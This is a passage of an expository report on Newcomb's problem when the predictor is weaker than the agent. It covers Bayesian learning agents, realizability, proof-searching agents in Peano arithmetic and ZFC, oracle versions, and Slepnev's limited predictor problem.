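# Newcomb's problem when the predictor is weaker, coarser or noisier than the agent

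## Newcomb's problem, Bayesian agents and the ways a predictor can be weaker

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds a small sum and an opaque one that holds either a large prize or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor guesses the choice and prepares the opaque box, putting the prize in it if it expects one-boxing and leaving it empty if it expects two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is usually right.

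Nozick used $1,000 and $1 million. Smaller numbers make the arithmetic easier, so here the transparent box always holds k = 1, and the opaque box holds either M = 10 or nothing.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | 0 |
| Agent two-boxes | 11 | 1 |

The dominance argument favours two-boxing. The predictor has already acted, so the column is fixed, and two-boxing pays 1 more in either column.

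The expected-value argument usually favours one-boxing. If the predictor has accuracy α, meaning that its prediction matches the agent's choice with probability α, one-boxing earns 10α on average and two-boxing earns α + 11(1 − α), or 11 − 10α. One-boxing earns more on average whenever α is above 0.55. At α = 0.9, the averages are 9 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing.

Readers of *Scientific American* who did this calculation for the original amounts got a threshold of 0.5005. Nozick, writing in Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), counted 89 one-boxers and 37 two-boxers among the first 148 letters from readers. By contrast, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

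The two camps disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about the prediction. Evidential decision theorists do, so they use one probability of a full box for one-boxing and another for two-boxing. Causal decision theorists object that a choice cannot alter a past prediction. They use a single probability p for both actions, which gives 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 1 for two-boxing. Nozick supported them with the parallel case of a man who may have inherited a fatal gene that also inclines its carriers towards scholarship. The man picks baseball over graduate school because an academic career would be bad news about his genes. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's career cannot change who his father was. One-boxers reply that people who reason as they do end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision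 Theory*, two-boxers grant this but answer that the problem rewards irrationality.

Newcomb's problem works with a much less capable predictor than most tellings use. Nozick imagined a visitor from another planet who measures the state of people's brains. Everitt and colleagues give the examples of spouses who predict each other's faithfulness and employers who predict whether a new hire is trustworthy. They note that the predictor need not be much better than chance when the stakes are high enough.

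### A Bayesian agent in the game

Whether an agent can represent its predictor depends on what kind of agent it is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the standard model, which comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for picking an action after each history. An environment ν specifies the probability ν(e | h, a) of each possible next percept e for every history h and action a.

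Suppose the agent plays Newcomb's game repeatedly and learns after each round what the opaque box held. In one very simple environment, the predictor fills the box in 70% of rounds, whatever the agent does. One-boxing then yields 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, while two-boxing yields 11 with probability 0.7 and 1 otherwise. These probabilities fully specify the environment, without describing how the predictor makes its guesses.

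The rule ν takes a history and an action as inputs, but not the policy. Everitt and colleagues call this model dualistic, meaning that the environment has no information about the agent beyond its actions. A predictor that examines how the agent decides does not fit that description. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use Newcomb's problem as an example of an environment that responds to the policy itself. One can still write an ordinary rule for any one agent by inserting what that agent would do wherever the predictor consults it, but a different agent would need a different rule.

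A Bayesian agent does not know the true environment. It starts with a hypothesis class, a countable set of candidate environments, and gives each a positive prior weight w(ν). Its forecast is the weighted average of theirs, which Leike calls a Bayesian mixture:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

Here w(ν | h) is the weight of ν after history h. Bayes' rule raises the weight of environments that gave high probability to what happened and lowers the weight of the others. For example, an agent might have two hypotheses, that the predictor fills the box in 90% of rounds or in 10%, and start with a weight of one half on each. After one full box the first hypothesis has weight 0.9, and after two about 0.988.

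### What realizability guarantees

An environment is realizable for an agent if it belongs to the agent's hypothesis class. Game theorists call the same condition a grain of truth. If the true environment has prior weight w, the agent's mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least w times its true probability, so the agent never assigns probability zero to something that happens. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that the agent's forecasts converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities along the history that actually occurs. If the true environment and the agent's policy are both deterministic, an agent that always guesses the most likely next percept is wrong at most log₂(1/w) times, so a prior weight of 1/1024 allows at most ten errors. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) stress in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that convergence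 holds even when the future differs from the past, so the theorem covers a predictor that is itself learning.

The guarantee does not extend to actions the agent never takes. Consider an agent that cares only about the current round and has two hypotheses. One is that the opaque box is always empty. The other, which is true but has a weight of only 0.05, is that the box is full in exactly those rounds in which the agent one-boxes. The agent values one-boxing at 0.5 and two-boxing at 1, so it two-boxes. It receives 1, as both hypotheses implied, so the weights do not change. The agent can go on like this forever, forecasting perfectly and earning 9 less than it could in every round. Leike makes the general point that such an agent learns the value of its own policy, which may be far below the value of the best one.

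Without realizability, a Bayesian agent has weaker guarantees. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that its forecasts still never fall behind those of its best hypothesis by more than a fixed amount, which depends on that hypothesis's prior weight. But the posterior weights can swing back and forth forever, and the agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated. Leike describes an extreme case. Adapted to Newcomb's problem, it involves an opponent that computes the agent's forecast for the opaque box and then does whatever the agent thinks less likely. The agent gives the wrong outcome a probability of at least one half in every round, although anyone who knew the opponent's rule would never be wrong.

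### Why a predictor that runs the agent does not fit

That opponent has to compute what the agent computes, and so does a predictor that simulates the agent from start to finish. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alternatives to Bayesian learning theory, explained the difficulty on the podcast AXRP. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must take less computation than the agent does. If every hypothesis in the class takes at most a million steps per round, the agent, which consults many of them, takes more than a million. A predictor that runs the whole agent takes at least as long as the agent, so no hypothesis in the class can carry out the predictor's calculation. Adding slower hypotheses does not help, because they increase the agent's computation and therefore the predictor's. As Leike summarizes it, a Bayesian agent "usually needs to be more powerful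 than its environment".

There are exceptions, because realizability concerns which percepts follow which actions, and a rule that takes little computation sometimes reproduces the output of one that takes much more. If an agent one-boxes after every history, a predictor that simulates it in full will always fill the box, so the hypothesis "the box is always full" matches that predictor exactly. (A reward-maximizing agent might not keep one-boxing once it believed this.) A more ambitious solution is the reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the device. The oracle may answer at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. Leike used it to construct a large class of policies that contains the Bayesian agents reasoning about that class, and Meulemans and colleagues extended the approach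 to agents that also predict their own actions. However, no ordinary computer can run such an oracle, and the agents in these constructions are evenly matched because they all have access to the same one.

### Four senses of "weaker"

A predictor can also fall short of the agent, and it can do so in at least four ways.

The most obvious way a predictor can be weaker than the agent is in running time. If the agent deliberates for 5,000 steps and the predictor can simulate only 1,000 of them, the predictor has to guess before it sees the decision. In this report, a compute asymmetry is any difference in how much computation the predictor and the agent can run.

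A reasoner's proof strength is the range of theorems its axioms can prove, however long it searches. Suppose an agent one-boxes in round n unless n encodes a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. A predictor that reasons from those axioms can check any single round by calculation. But if the axioms are consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that it can never prove that the agent one-boxes in every round. A predictor that uses standard set theory can prove this, while giving the weaker predictor a faster computer would not help. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a related difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, which makes it hard for a reasoner to consistently trust one more powerful than itself.

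Predictors also differ in their information about the agent. One may have the source code, another only a record of past choices, and a third may also see the random bits the agent uses to break ties or to experiment. Demski and Garrabrant describe a job interviewer who can read an applicant's source code but cannot foresee a theft the applicant commits as a random experiment. Whether the predictor has access to the random bits can change which policy is best. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a game in which a predictor runs a copy of the agent and puts $3 in whichever of two boxes the copy does not take. The best policy is to pick a box at random if the agent and copy can randomize independently, and to take neither box if they cannot, because the agent would then always pick the empty one.

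Resolution is how finely the predictor distinguishes between agents. A predictor might fill the box for every agent of a certain type, and so treat a committed one-boxer and a habitual two-boxer of that type alike. Resolution can be low even when the predictor has plenty of information, since it may reduce an agent's complete source code to one number. Meulemans and colleagues draw a similar contrast in earlier work on cooperation, between models in which agents read each other's code and models in which they see only a single similarity score.

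A predictor can be weaker because it has less information or because it has less running time, so "a weaker predictor" is ambiguous until the dimension is specified. Suppose an agent one-boxes with probability 0.9, according to a private random draw. A predictor with a data centre and the agent's full source code, but no access to the draw, does best by always predicting one-boxing, and it is right 90% of the time. It always fills the box, so the agent averages 10.1. A predictor that has only a pocket calculator but can see the draw compares it with 0.9 and is never wrong, so the agent averages 9.1. Nozick anticipated random choice and stipulated that his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random, which would cut this agent's average to 0.1.

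Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a predictor's strength, because it also depends on the agent. A predictor that merely counts past choices will be right every time about an agent that never varies. Kosoy said in the interview that if other agents are predicting us, "it means that we cannot predict them". That is a fair conclusion about a predictor that runs the whole agent, but if the predictor only counts the agent's past choices, the agent can easily keep the same count. It may then know what is in the opaque box before it chooses, a situation that decision theorists call "agent simulates predictor".

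## Agents that can compute the prediction before acting

The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed the agent-simulates-predictor problem in April 2010, distilling it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Wei Dai and others had discussed. Drescher's predictor has only a high-level understanding of the agent. It knows which decision theory the agent follows and how much computing power the agent has, but it does not simulate the agent in detail. The agent, however, can simulate the predictor from start to finish.

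Drescher aimed the problem at updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in 2009. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the theory as a combination of two ideas. The agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single action, and it evaluates each policy by considering what would follow if its own decision algorithm produced that policy. The second idea leads the agent to one-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, because a predictor that runs the same algorithm must get the same answer.

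Drescher's agent first runs the predictor and so learns the amount b in the opaque box, either 0 or 10. Because the agent has calculated b, it gives that value probability 1 whether it supposes that it one-boxes or that it two-boxes. Two-boxing pays 1 more whatever b is, so by the dominance argument the agent takes both boxes. The predictor knows how such an agent reasons, so it can work out this choice without running anything. It leaves the opaque box empty, the agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent receives 1.

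An agent with too little computing power to run the predictor might have done better. It would have to reason about the prediction in general terms, as something that depends on how it decides, and so could one-box and collect 10. The extra computing power seems to leave the agent 9 worse off, even though the simulation contains no error.

The predictor can foresee the agent's choice even if the agent treats the prediction as the same whatever it chooses, though some readers thought these two assumptions contradicted each other. Suppose the predictor expects two-boxing, and the agent two-boxes. The agent also believes that the box would have been empty even if it had one-boxed, and nothing that happens in the game tests this belief.

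### An agent that searches for proofs

"High-level understanding" is a vague phrase, and later versions of the problem replace it with something exact. Both players become programs that search for mathematical proofs about each other. Soares and Fallenstein set out the agent's program in a general form. It has a description of the game, a description of its own code, and a list of possible payoffs from best to worst. In Newcomb's problem it does the following:

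1. Search for a proof that one of the two actions yields M + k = 11. If there is one, take that action.
2. Otherwise, search for a proof that one of the actions yields M = 10, and take that action.
3. Otherwise, do the same for k = 1, and then for 0.
4. If every search fails, two-box.

Here "one-boxing yields 10" is short for a conditional statement: if this program outputs one-boxing, then the payoff is 10.

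This agent does well in the ordinary problem, where the predictor runs the agent's program and fills the opaque box only if the program one-boxes. The rules imply that the agent gets 1 if it two-boxes and 10 if it one-boxes. Its search for an action that yields 11 finds nothing, and its search for one that yields 10 finds one-boxing, so it one-boxes.

But the method has a weakness, because in logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. If an agent two-boxes, then "if the agent one-boxes, the payoff is 11" is true, and so is every other such statement about what one-boxing would yield. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that can pick High, Med or Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1, and always picks Low. One can prove that the program never picks Med, and therefore that picking Med yields 3, so a proof search may recommend Med as the program's best option.

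An agent that evaluates its own options in this way has some protection against misleading proofs about what it will do. Suppose its axioms proved that it would not take a certain action. It could then prove that this action yields the highest payoff on the list, and it would take the action unless it had first found another with an equal payoff. Taking the action would make the proved statement false. So if the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements, the misleading proof cannot exist. The arguments below use this reasoning several times.

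### Slepnev's version

Vladimir Slepnev published a formal version of Drescher's problem in May 2011. The agent examines every proof up to some length L and then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The predictor examines only proofs up to a much smaller length N. If it finds a proof of what the agent will do, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty accordingly.

The predictor's one advantage is that its axioms include the statement that the agent's axioms are consistent, meaning that they never prove both a statement and its negation. The agent's own axioms cannot prove this, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states that no consistent system of axioms can prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for arithmetic and a program could list its axioms.

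With the extra axiom, the predictor can conclude that the agent will two-box. The agent has time to run the predictor, so it will find a proof that the opaque box holds b, for some b. It will therefore find proofs that one-boxing yields b and that two-boxing yields b + 1. If it one-boxes, it must have found another proof that one-boxing yields at least b + 1. But then its axioms would assign two different payoffs to an action it really takes, which would make them inconsistent, and the extra axiom rules this out.

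This argument is short enough to fit within the length N because the predictor does not need to know b or run any part of the agent's enormous search. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets 1. Drescher's high-level understanding takes the form of an axiom here. The predictor has much less running time than the agent, but it uses a stronger proof system.

### Two systems of axioms and a lemma

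In 2015 the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire worked out a version in which the two players use well-known systems of axioms that differ in proof strength. He also worked out what happens when they swap roles.

The weaker system is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for whole numbers. They include the principle of induction, by which every whole number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. Whole numbers can encode formulas, proofs and runs of programs, so PA can prove statements about programs and about what PA itself can prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes a branch of logic that studies statements about provability. If a program stops, PA can prove what it outputs, because a complete record of the run amounts to a proof.

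The stronger system is ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), which mathematicians commonly use as a foundation for all of mathematics. ZFC can treat the whole numbers as a single set and use that set to prove that PA is sound. PA cannot prove its own soundness, because that would imply its consistency, which PA also cannot prove.

LaVictoire's lemma concerns a program that always outputs 1 or 2 and that stops within T steps, where ZFC has a short proof of this time limit. "Short" here means that the proof grows only as fast as log T, roughly the number of digits in T. The lemma states that ZFC then has a similarly short proof of the following:

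The program outputs 1 if and only if PA proves that the program outputs 1.

One half of this follows from soundness. If PA proves that the program outputs 1, then it does output 1, because everything PA proves is true. ZFC can prove this in general, so the proof gets no longer for slower programs. The other half follows from the time limit. If the program outputs 1, the record of its run gives a PA proof of that fact. The record may be far too long to write down, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists. (A commenter noted that the record, counted in symbols, grows faster than T. The lemma survives, because it sets no limit on the length of the PA proof.)

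### LaVictoire's two cases

| | Agent's search | Predictor's search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | ZFC proofs up to length N | PA proofs of any length | One-boxes, gets 10 |
| Case 2 | PA proofs of any length | ZFC proofs up to length N | Two-boxes, gets 1 |

In both cases the predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes, and it stops at the first one it finds. It fills the opaque box if it has proved that the agent one-boxes and otherwise leaves it empty, including when it finds no proof.

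In case 1 the agent has the stronger axioms and a limited search.

1. The agent's search is long, but ZFC has a short proof of a limit on it. For example, there are fewer than 2^1000001 binary strings of up to a million digits. That number has more than 300,000 decimal digits, but the expression for it takes nine characters. So the lemma applies to the agent's program.
2. If N is large enough, ZFC proves within length N that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does. ZFC also proves that PA is sound, so the predictor cannot stumble on a false proof first. It follows that one-boxing yields 10, since the box will be full, and that two-boxing yields 1, since it will be empty.
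3. The agent searches for a proof of 11 and fails. If it found a proof that two-boxing yields 11, it would two-box, and ZFC could prove this from the record of the run. ZFC would then prove both that the payoff is 11 and, by step 2, that it is 1. That cannot happen if ZFC is consistent. A proof that one-boxing yields 11 would lead to a similar contradiction, because one-boxing never pays more than 10.
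4. The agent searches for a proof of 10. Two-boxing pays either 11 or 1, so a proof that it yields 10 would again produce a contradiction. The proof from step 2 that one-boxing yields 10 does exist, and the agent one-boxes.
5. The agent has stopped after a finite run, so PA proves that it one-boxes. The predictor eventually reaches this proof and fills the box.

In step 2, the agent can link its action to the prediction only because its axioms are strong enough to prove that the predictor's axioms are sound. In step 5, the predictor has to search far enough to find the record of everything the agent did. The agent can't prove in advance that the box is full, because it could then also prove that two-boxing yields 11, and step 3 excludes such a proof. It knows only how the prediction depends on its action.

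In case 2 the players swap systems. The agent now searches all PA proofs, however long, before it moves on from 11 to 10 and then to 1. An ordinary program would run forever if such a search found nothing, so the agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program will ever stop. The agent can use it to check whether a search would succeed.

1. The predictor's search now has a limit, so the lemma applies to the predictor's program. ZFC has a short proof that the predictor fills the box if and only if PA proves that it does.
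2. Suppose the box is full. Then PA proves that it is full, and therefore that two-boxing yields 11. The agent finds this in its first search and two-boxes. It could one-box only if PA also proved that one-boxing yields 11. In that case it would receive 10, and PA would have proved something false.
3. Suppose the box is empty. PA proves this as well, and therefore that two-boxing yields 1. The searches for 11 and 10 find nothing, since the agent would act on any such proof and receive at most 1, and PA would again be unsound. When the agent searches for 1, it finds two-boxing. A proof that one-boxing yields 1 would also be misleading, because one-boxing would pay 0.
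4. The agent two-boxes on either supposition. Steps 2 and 3 are short, and ZFC can carry them out within length N. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets 1.

This time the predictor uses its proof strength in steps 2 and 3, where it relies on the soundness of PA to rule out misleading proofs. It never has to run the agent. The agent's search is long enough to find the record of the predictor's entire run, so the agent can prove what the box contains and apply that theorem to both actions.

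In both cases, neither player is stronger in every respect. The agent with the longer search gets 9 less than the agent with the shorter one, but it also has weaker axioms, so we cannot tell from this comparison alone which difference causes the loss.

### A version with oracles

Jessica Taylor, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, had the idea for a cleaner version, which LaVictoire wrote up. It gives both players oracles and removes the length N.

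ZFC remains one of the two systems. The other, PA + Π1, is PA with every true Π1 statement added as an axiom. A Π1 statement says that all whole numbers pass some test, where a finite calculation can check the test for any particular number. One example is the statement that a certain program never halts, since one can check for each n that the program is still running after n steps. The axioms of PA + Π1 therefore include the answers a halting oracle would give. An ordinary halting oracle is enough to determine what ZFC proves, but to determine what PA + Π1 proves, a player needs a second-level oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that themselves consult a halting oracle.

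A new lemma replaces the old one. For any statement built from Π1 statements with "and", "or" and "not", ZFC proves that the statement is true if and only if PA + Π1 proves it. If PA + Π1 proves the statement, then it is true, again by soundness, which ZFC can establish for PA + Π1. Conversely, suppose the statement is true. Any Π1 statement in it that is true is already an axiom. If one is false, it has a counterexample, and a calculation with that number disproves it.

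The lemma covers whichever player consults the oracle for ZFC, because "ZFC does not prove this" is a Π1 statement, which means that no number encodes a proof. The rest of the argument is unchanged. An agent with the ZFC oracle one-boxes against a predictor with the second-level oracle and gets 10. If the oracles are swapped, the agent can compute the prediction, so it two-boxes and gets 1.

The new version does not require estimating proof lengths or assuming that N is "large enough". It still separates the two kinds of strength, because one player's axioms prove that the other's axioms are sound, while the other player's oracle can settle questions that the first player's oracle cannot. The drawback is that no computer can run either player, although there is also a finite version in which both players have limits, one far higher than the other.

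Logicians can nevertheless analyse agents of this kind. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate an agent that asks a halting oracle about PA proofs into formulas of provability logic, from which an ordinary program can compute what the agent would do. The translation reflects the fact that the environment can run the agent, whereas the agent has to use proofs to find out what its actions lead to. The oracle also keeps the agent from proving what it will do. The agent's action is already determined, but, as *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* puts it, determinism is "just out of the formal system's reach". In case 2 the agent can work out the prediction, even though it still cannot prove what its own action will be.

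### Does the agent have reason to trust the predictor?

One objection is that the agent in case 2 may be right to two-box. It reasons in PA, which cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. The agent can prove that the predictor found a ZFC proof of two-boxing, but it cannot conclude from this that it will two-box. As far as it can establish, it might one-box, and the prediction would then have been wrong. An agent that knows the box is empty, and has no proof that the predictor is reliable, seems to have a good reason to take the extra 1. The same objection applies to Slepnev's version.

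The commenter who raised this point still found the result worrying. The agent proves that one-boxing yields 0 but does not prove that it yields 10. One might expect it to prove neither statement if it merely lacked information about the predictor, or both if the trouble came from reasoning about an action it never takes, since a false assumption implies everything. The statement it does prove is true in the logical sense, but it is a poor guide to what happens to agents that one-box, because the agent in case 1 one-boxes and gets 10.

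One can also test the objection by giving the agent the trust it lacks. Let its axioms be ZFC plus the statement that ZFC is sound, and leave its search unlimited. The agent can still prove what the opaque box holds, so it still takes both boxes, but the predictor can no longer prove that it will. The predictor's axioms are now a subset of the agent's, so the agent could also find any proof the predictor found, and an agent facing an empty box cannot prove that it will not one-box, for the reason given earlier. The predictor therefore finds no proof and follows its default rule. Under LaVictoire's rule it leaves the box empty, and the agent gets 1, as before. If the default were to fill the box, the agent would take both boxes and get 11.

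If both players' axioms are sound, any agent of this type that can prove what the box holds ends up with 1 against a predictor that fills the box only when it has proved that the agent will one-box. The agent's lack of trust therefore does not explain its loss. The predictor's extra proof strength changes why the box is empty. In case 2 the predictor has proved that the agent will two-box, while here it has proved nothing.

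The agent and the predictor also can't both have consistent axioms that prove the other's axioms consistent. Suppose they did. If the agent's axioms were inconsistent, a finite calculation would show it, so the predictor's axioms would prove that inconsistency. They would also prove the agent's axioms consistent, so they would be inconsistent themselves. The agent's axioms are strong enough to carry out this argument, and they already prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. They would therefore prove their own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only inconsistent axioms can do. One commenter called the predictor's advantage in Slepnev's version unfair because the agent could never have a matching axiom.

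If trust is not the remedy, the agent could compute the prediction and then ignore it, or choose a policy beforehand, as later proposals suggest. Slepnev agreed that ignoring the prediction would work, but said that the 2011 formalization gave the agent no way to do so.

In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov (2012) argues that an agent needs to see different outcomes for different actions in order to compare them, but an agent that has simulated the predictor sees the same prediction whether it one-boxes or two-boxes. To fix this, Nesov suggests a rule that stops the agent from learning the prediction too early. The predictor tries to prove that the agent one-boxes, and predicts two-boxing if it fails. The agent first searches for proofs for a small number of steps, and two-boxes if it finds a proof in that time that the predictor predicts one-boxing.

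The rule should never come into play, even though it looks self-defeating. A sound predictor predicts one-boxing only if the agent one-boxes, so the agent cannot find a proof that would make it do the opposite. It may still be able to prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor will predict one-boxing, and that proof is all it needs to prefer one-boxing. The agent might also be simple enough for the weak predictor to predict.

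In the discussion that followed, Dai objected that if the predictor does predict one-boxing, a record of its run proves this, and a powerful agent will find the record. Nesov answered that the agent decides before it gets that far, having used only a small part of its computing power. Dai also asked how an agent would know which parts of the world are opponents whose decisions it should avoid computing. Nesov thought the agent might apply the rule to all sorts of facts, as long as it could still prove what those facts would be if it took each action. But Nesov left this as an open problem, along with the proof that both players would settle on one-boxing.

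## Predictors that can run the agent for only so many steps

The predictors in the proof-based problems reason about the agent without running it. A more obvious method is to run the agent's program. In March 2012, less than two weeks after Nesov's proposal, Slepnev published a version of Newcomb's problem that works this way and gave Dai much of the credit. In this "limited predictor problem", the predictor runs the agent for N steps, where N now counts steps of computation rather than the length of proofs. If the agent has chosen by then, the predictor fills the opaque box for one-boxing and leaves it empty for two-boxing. If the agent is still deliberating, the predictor assumes that it will two-box and leaves the box empty.

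| | Agent decides within N steps | Agent takes more than N steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | 0 |
| Agent two-boxes | 1 | 1 |

No agent can get 11 in this game, because the only way to make the predictor guess wrong is to run past its limit and then one-box, which pays nothing.

In the standard problem, the agent can think for as long as it likes without penalty. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) treats ample thinking time after the predictor has set up the boxes as crucial, because earlier deliberation might causally influence the prediction, and evidential and causal decision theorists might then give the same advice. Slepnev's agent can also think after the boxes are ready, but the predictor has already run the same program, so an agent that deliberates for too long has already lost the prize when it starts thinking.

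A program that one-boxes without deliberation gets 10. Slepnev wanted a more general program, one that reads a game's description and chooses well in this game and similar ones. For example, it should still choose well if the two actions swap labels, or if the predictor's copy of the agent contains extra spaces and comments. Such a program has to work out which action has the higher payoff, which takes time.

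### An agent with a halting oracle

Slepnev first considered an agent that can do this work instantly. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes its program, which uses the oracle to find out what a system of axioms such as PA can prove:

1. If the axioms prove that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each action such that the axioms prove "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff". If there is none for some action, give up.
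3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first step makes the agent's protection against misleading proofs explicit. If the axioms proved both that one-boxing yields 10 and that it yields 0, they would also prove that the agent does not one-box. The agent would then one-box, making that conclusion false, so sound axioms cannot prove both.

This agent does very little computation of its own. With two actions and four conceivable payoffs (0, 1, 10 and 11), it asks the oracle at most two questions in the first step and eight in the second. The axioms can therefore prove a limit on its running time. If N is above that limit, they also prove that the predictor will see the agent finish, and therefore that one-boxing yields 10 and two-boxing yields 1. The agent one-boxes and gets 10.

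However, the predictor in this version has no weakness that matters. It can follow the agent's calls to the oracle, and each call takes one step for the predictor, as it does for the agent. The predictor can therefore follow the hardest part of the agent's deliberation in very few steps.

### When N has no short description

Without an oracle, the agent has to search for proofs itself, and Slepnev found that it then fails for most values of N. The agent has trouble when N is algorithmically random, meaning that no program much shorter than the digits of N can output N. Most numbers are random in this sense. For example, there are 2^99 numbers with exactly 100 binary digits but fewer than 2^89 programs shorter than 89 binary digits, so these programs can output fewer than one in a thousand of those numbers.

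The predictor's program has to specify when to stop, so if N is random, the program is at least about as long as N in binary, or log₂ N digits. A proof about the game has to describe the game, including the predictor, so it is longer still. An agent that searches for proofs by trying all strings in order of length will need more than N steps to reach the proof.

If N has 100 binary digits, it is around 10^30 and at most 2^100 − 1. There are exactly 2^100 − 1 binary strings with fewer than 100 digits, counting the empty one, so even if the agent checks one string per step, it uses up all N steps before it reaches the first string of 100 digits. The proof it needs contains the 100 digits of N and the rest of the game's program. If the rest takes another 1,000 digits, the agent has to get through roughly 2^1100 strings, or about 10^331. The predictor stops and leaves the box empty long before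 then.

Giving the predictor more time does not help. Doubling N also makes the proof one digit longer, which doubles the number of strings to search. The situation is reversed in the proof-based problem in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, where the predictor benefits from proofs only about log N long. Such a proof is short, but finding it by exhaustive search takes about N steps.

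The argument applies only to exhaustive search. A programmer could write an agent that looks up N in the predictor's code, compares it with its own running time and one-boxes if N is larger. That agent would finish quickly, but it would work only for games laid out as the programmer expected. It is unclear how general a solution needs to be, and one reader who tried to construct a counterexample got stuck on what would count as solving the problem.

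### An agent that limits its own running time

A number such as 10^(10^(10^4)) has far too many digits to write out, but the expression for it takes only a few symbols. A predictor with this number as its step limit has a short program, and a proof about it can also be short. Slepnev designed an agent that succeeds in such cases by reasoning about how long it will run.

The agent searches for proofs of statements of this form: "if the agent takes this action and runs for fewer than g(L) steps, it gets this payoff". Here L is the length of the longest proof the agent needs, and g(L) is a limit on the time it takes to find proofs of that length and finish its other checks. The agent works as follows:

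1. Go through proofs in order of length until there is one such statement for each action.
2. Search all proofs up to a much greater length, such as 10^L, for a proof that the agent does not take some action. If there is one, take that action.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest proven payoff.

The long second search serves the same purpose as the first step of the agent with the oracle. If the agent first found a misleading proof that one-boxing yields 0, the second search would be long enough to also find the genuine proof that one-boxing yields 10. Together, the two proofs would show that the agent does not one-box, and it would then one-box. This can't happen if the axioms are sound, so the agent did not find the misleading proof first.

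The agent has to run for a very long time. If L is 1,000 binary digits, the second search covers proofs of up to 10^1000 digits, and there are more than 2^(10^1000) of those. The agent succeeds only if N is larger than g(L), so an N of 10^30 is far too small, but 10^(10^(10^4)) is more than enough. When N is large enough, the agent can prove that if it one-boxes within g(L) steps, the predictor will see it do so and fill the box, and it then one-boxes within that limit.

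The agent can assume a limit on its running time before it has finished running without making its reasoning circular. It proves only what follows if it stops in time, so it does not need to predict when it will stop, and its program ensures that it stops in time. A commenter asked whether the agent could leave out the condition about running time and simply prove that one-boxing yields 10. Slepnev was not sure, because the agent would have to prove a limit on its own search, whose length depends on which proofs it finds. The commenter eventually agreed that there was no obvious short proof.

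Slepnev thought the idea had wider uses. The usual agent works out how the payoff depends on its action, then takes the best action. A program could do the same for its running time or memory use, and might deliberately waste time or run for an even number of steps if the game rewarded this. The limited predictor problem doesn't require anything so elaborate, because finishing earlier with the same action never reduces the payoff.

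### Payoffs that depend on how the agent decides

Slepnev calls Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor decision-determined. The payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, so two programs that take the same action get the same payoff. The limited predictor problem does not have this property, since one program can one-box after 500 steps and get 10 while another one-boxes after N + 1 steps and gets nothing. Updateless decision theory was originally meant for decision-determined problems, so it needs changes here.

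A game can be criticized as unfair if it rewards a particular way of thinking. An extreme example from the discussion of Slepnev's earlier problem is a game that pays agents for picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. An agent that chooses by comparing payoffs cannot win that game unless it gives up choosing that way. The limited predictor seems less arbitrary, because it penalizes long deliberation only because it cannot follow it to the end.

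But this defence weakens as N shrinks. In the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), Kosoy joked about a "predictor" that is one line of code and always defects, with a note attached to explain that it defects only because it knows its opponent will. Slepnev's predictor behaves like this when N is 0. It always leaves the box empty, so an agent that one-boxes loses 1 and gains nothing. Demski, who thinks the problem with a weak predictor is worth solving, agreed that some predictors are so weak that the agent should ignore them. In Slepnev's game the cutoff is at least clear, because one-boxing is worthwhile only if the agent can decide to do so within N steps.

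### Deciding before simulating the predictor

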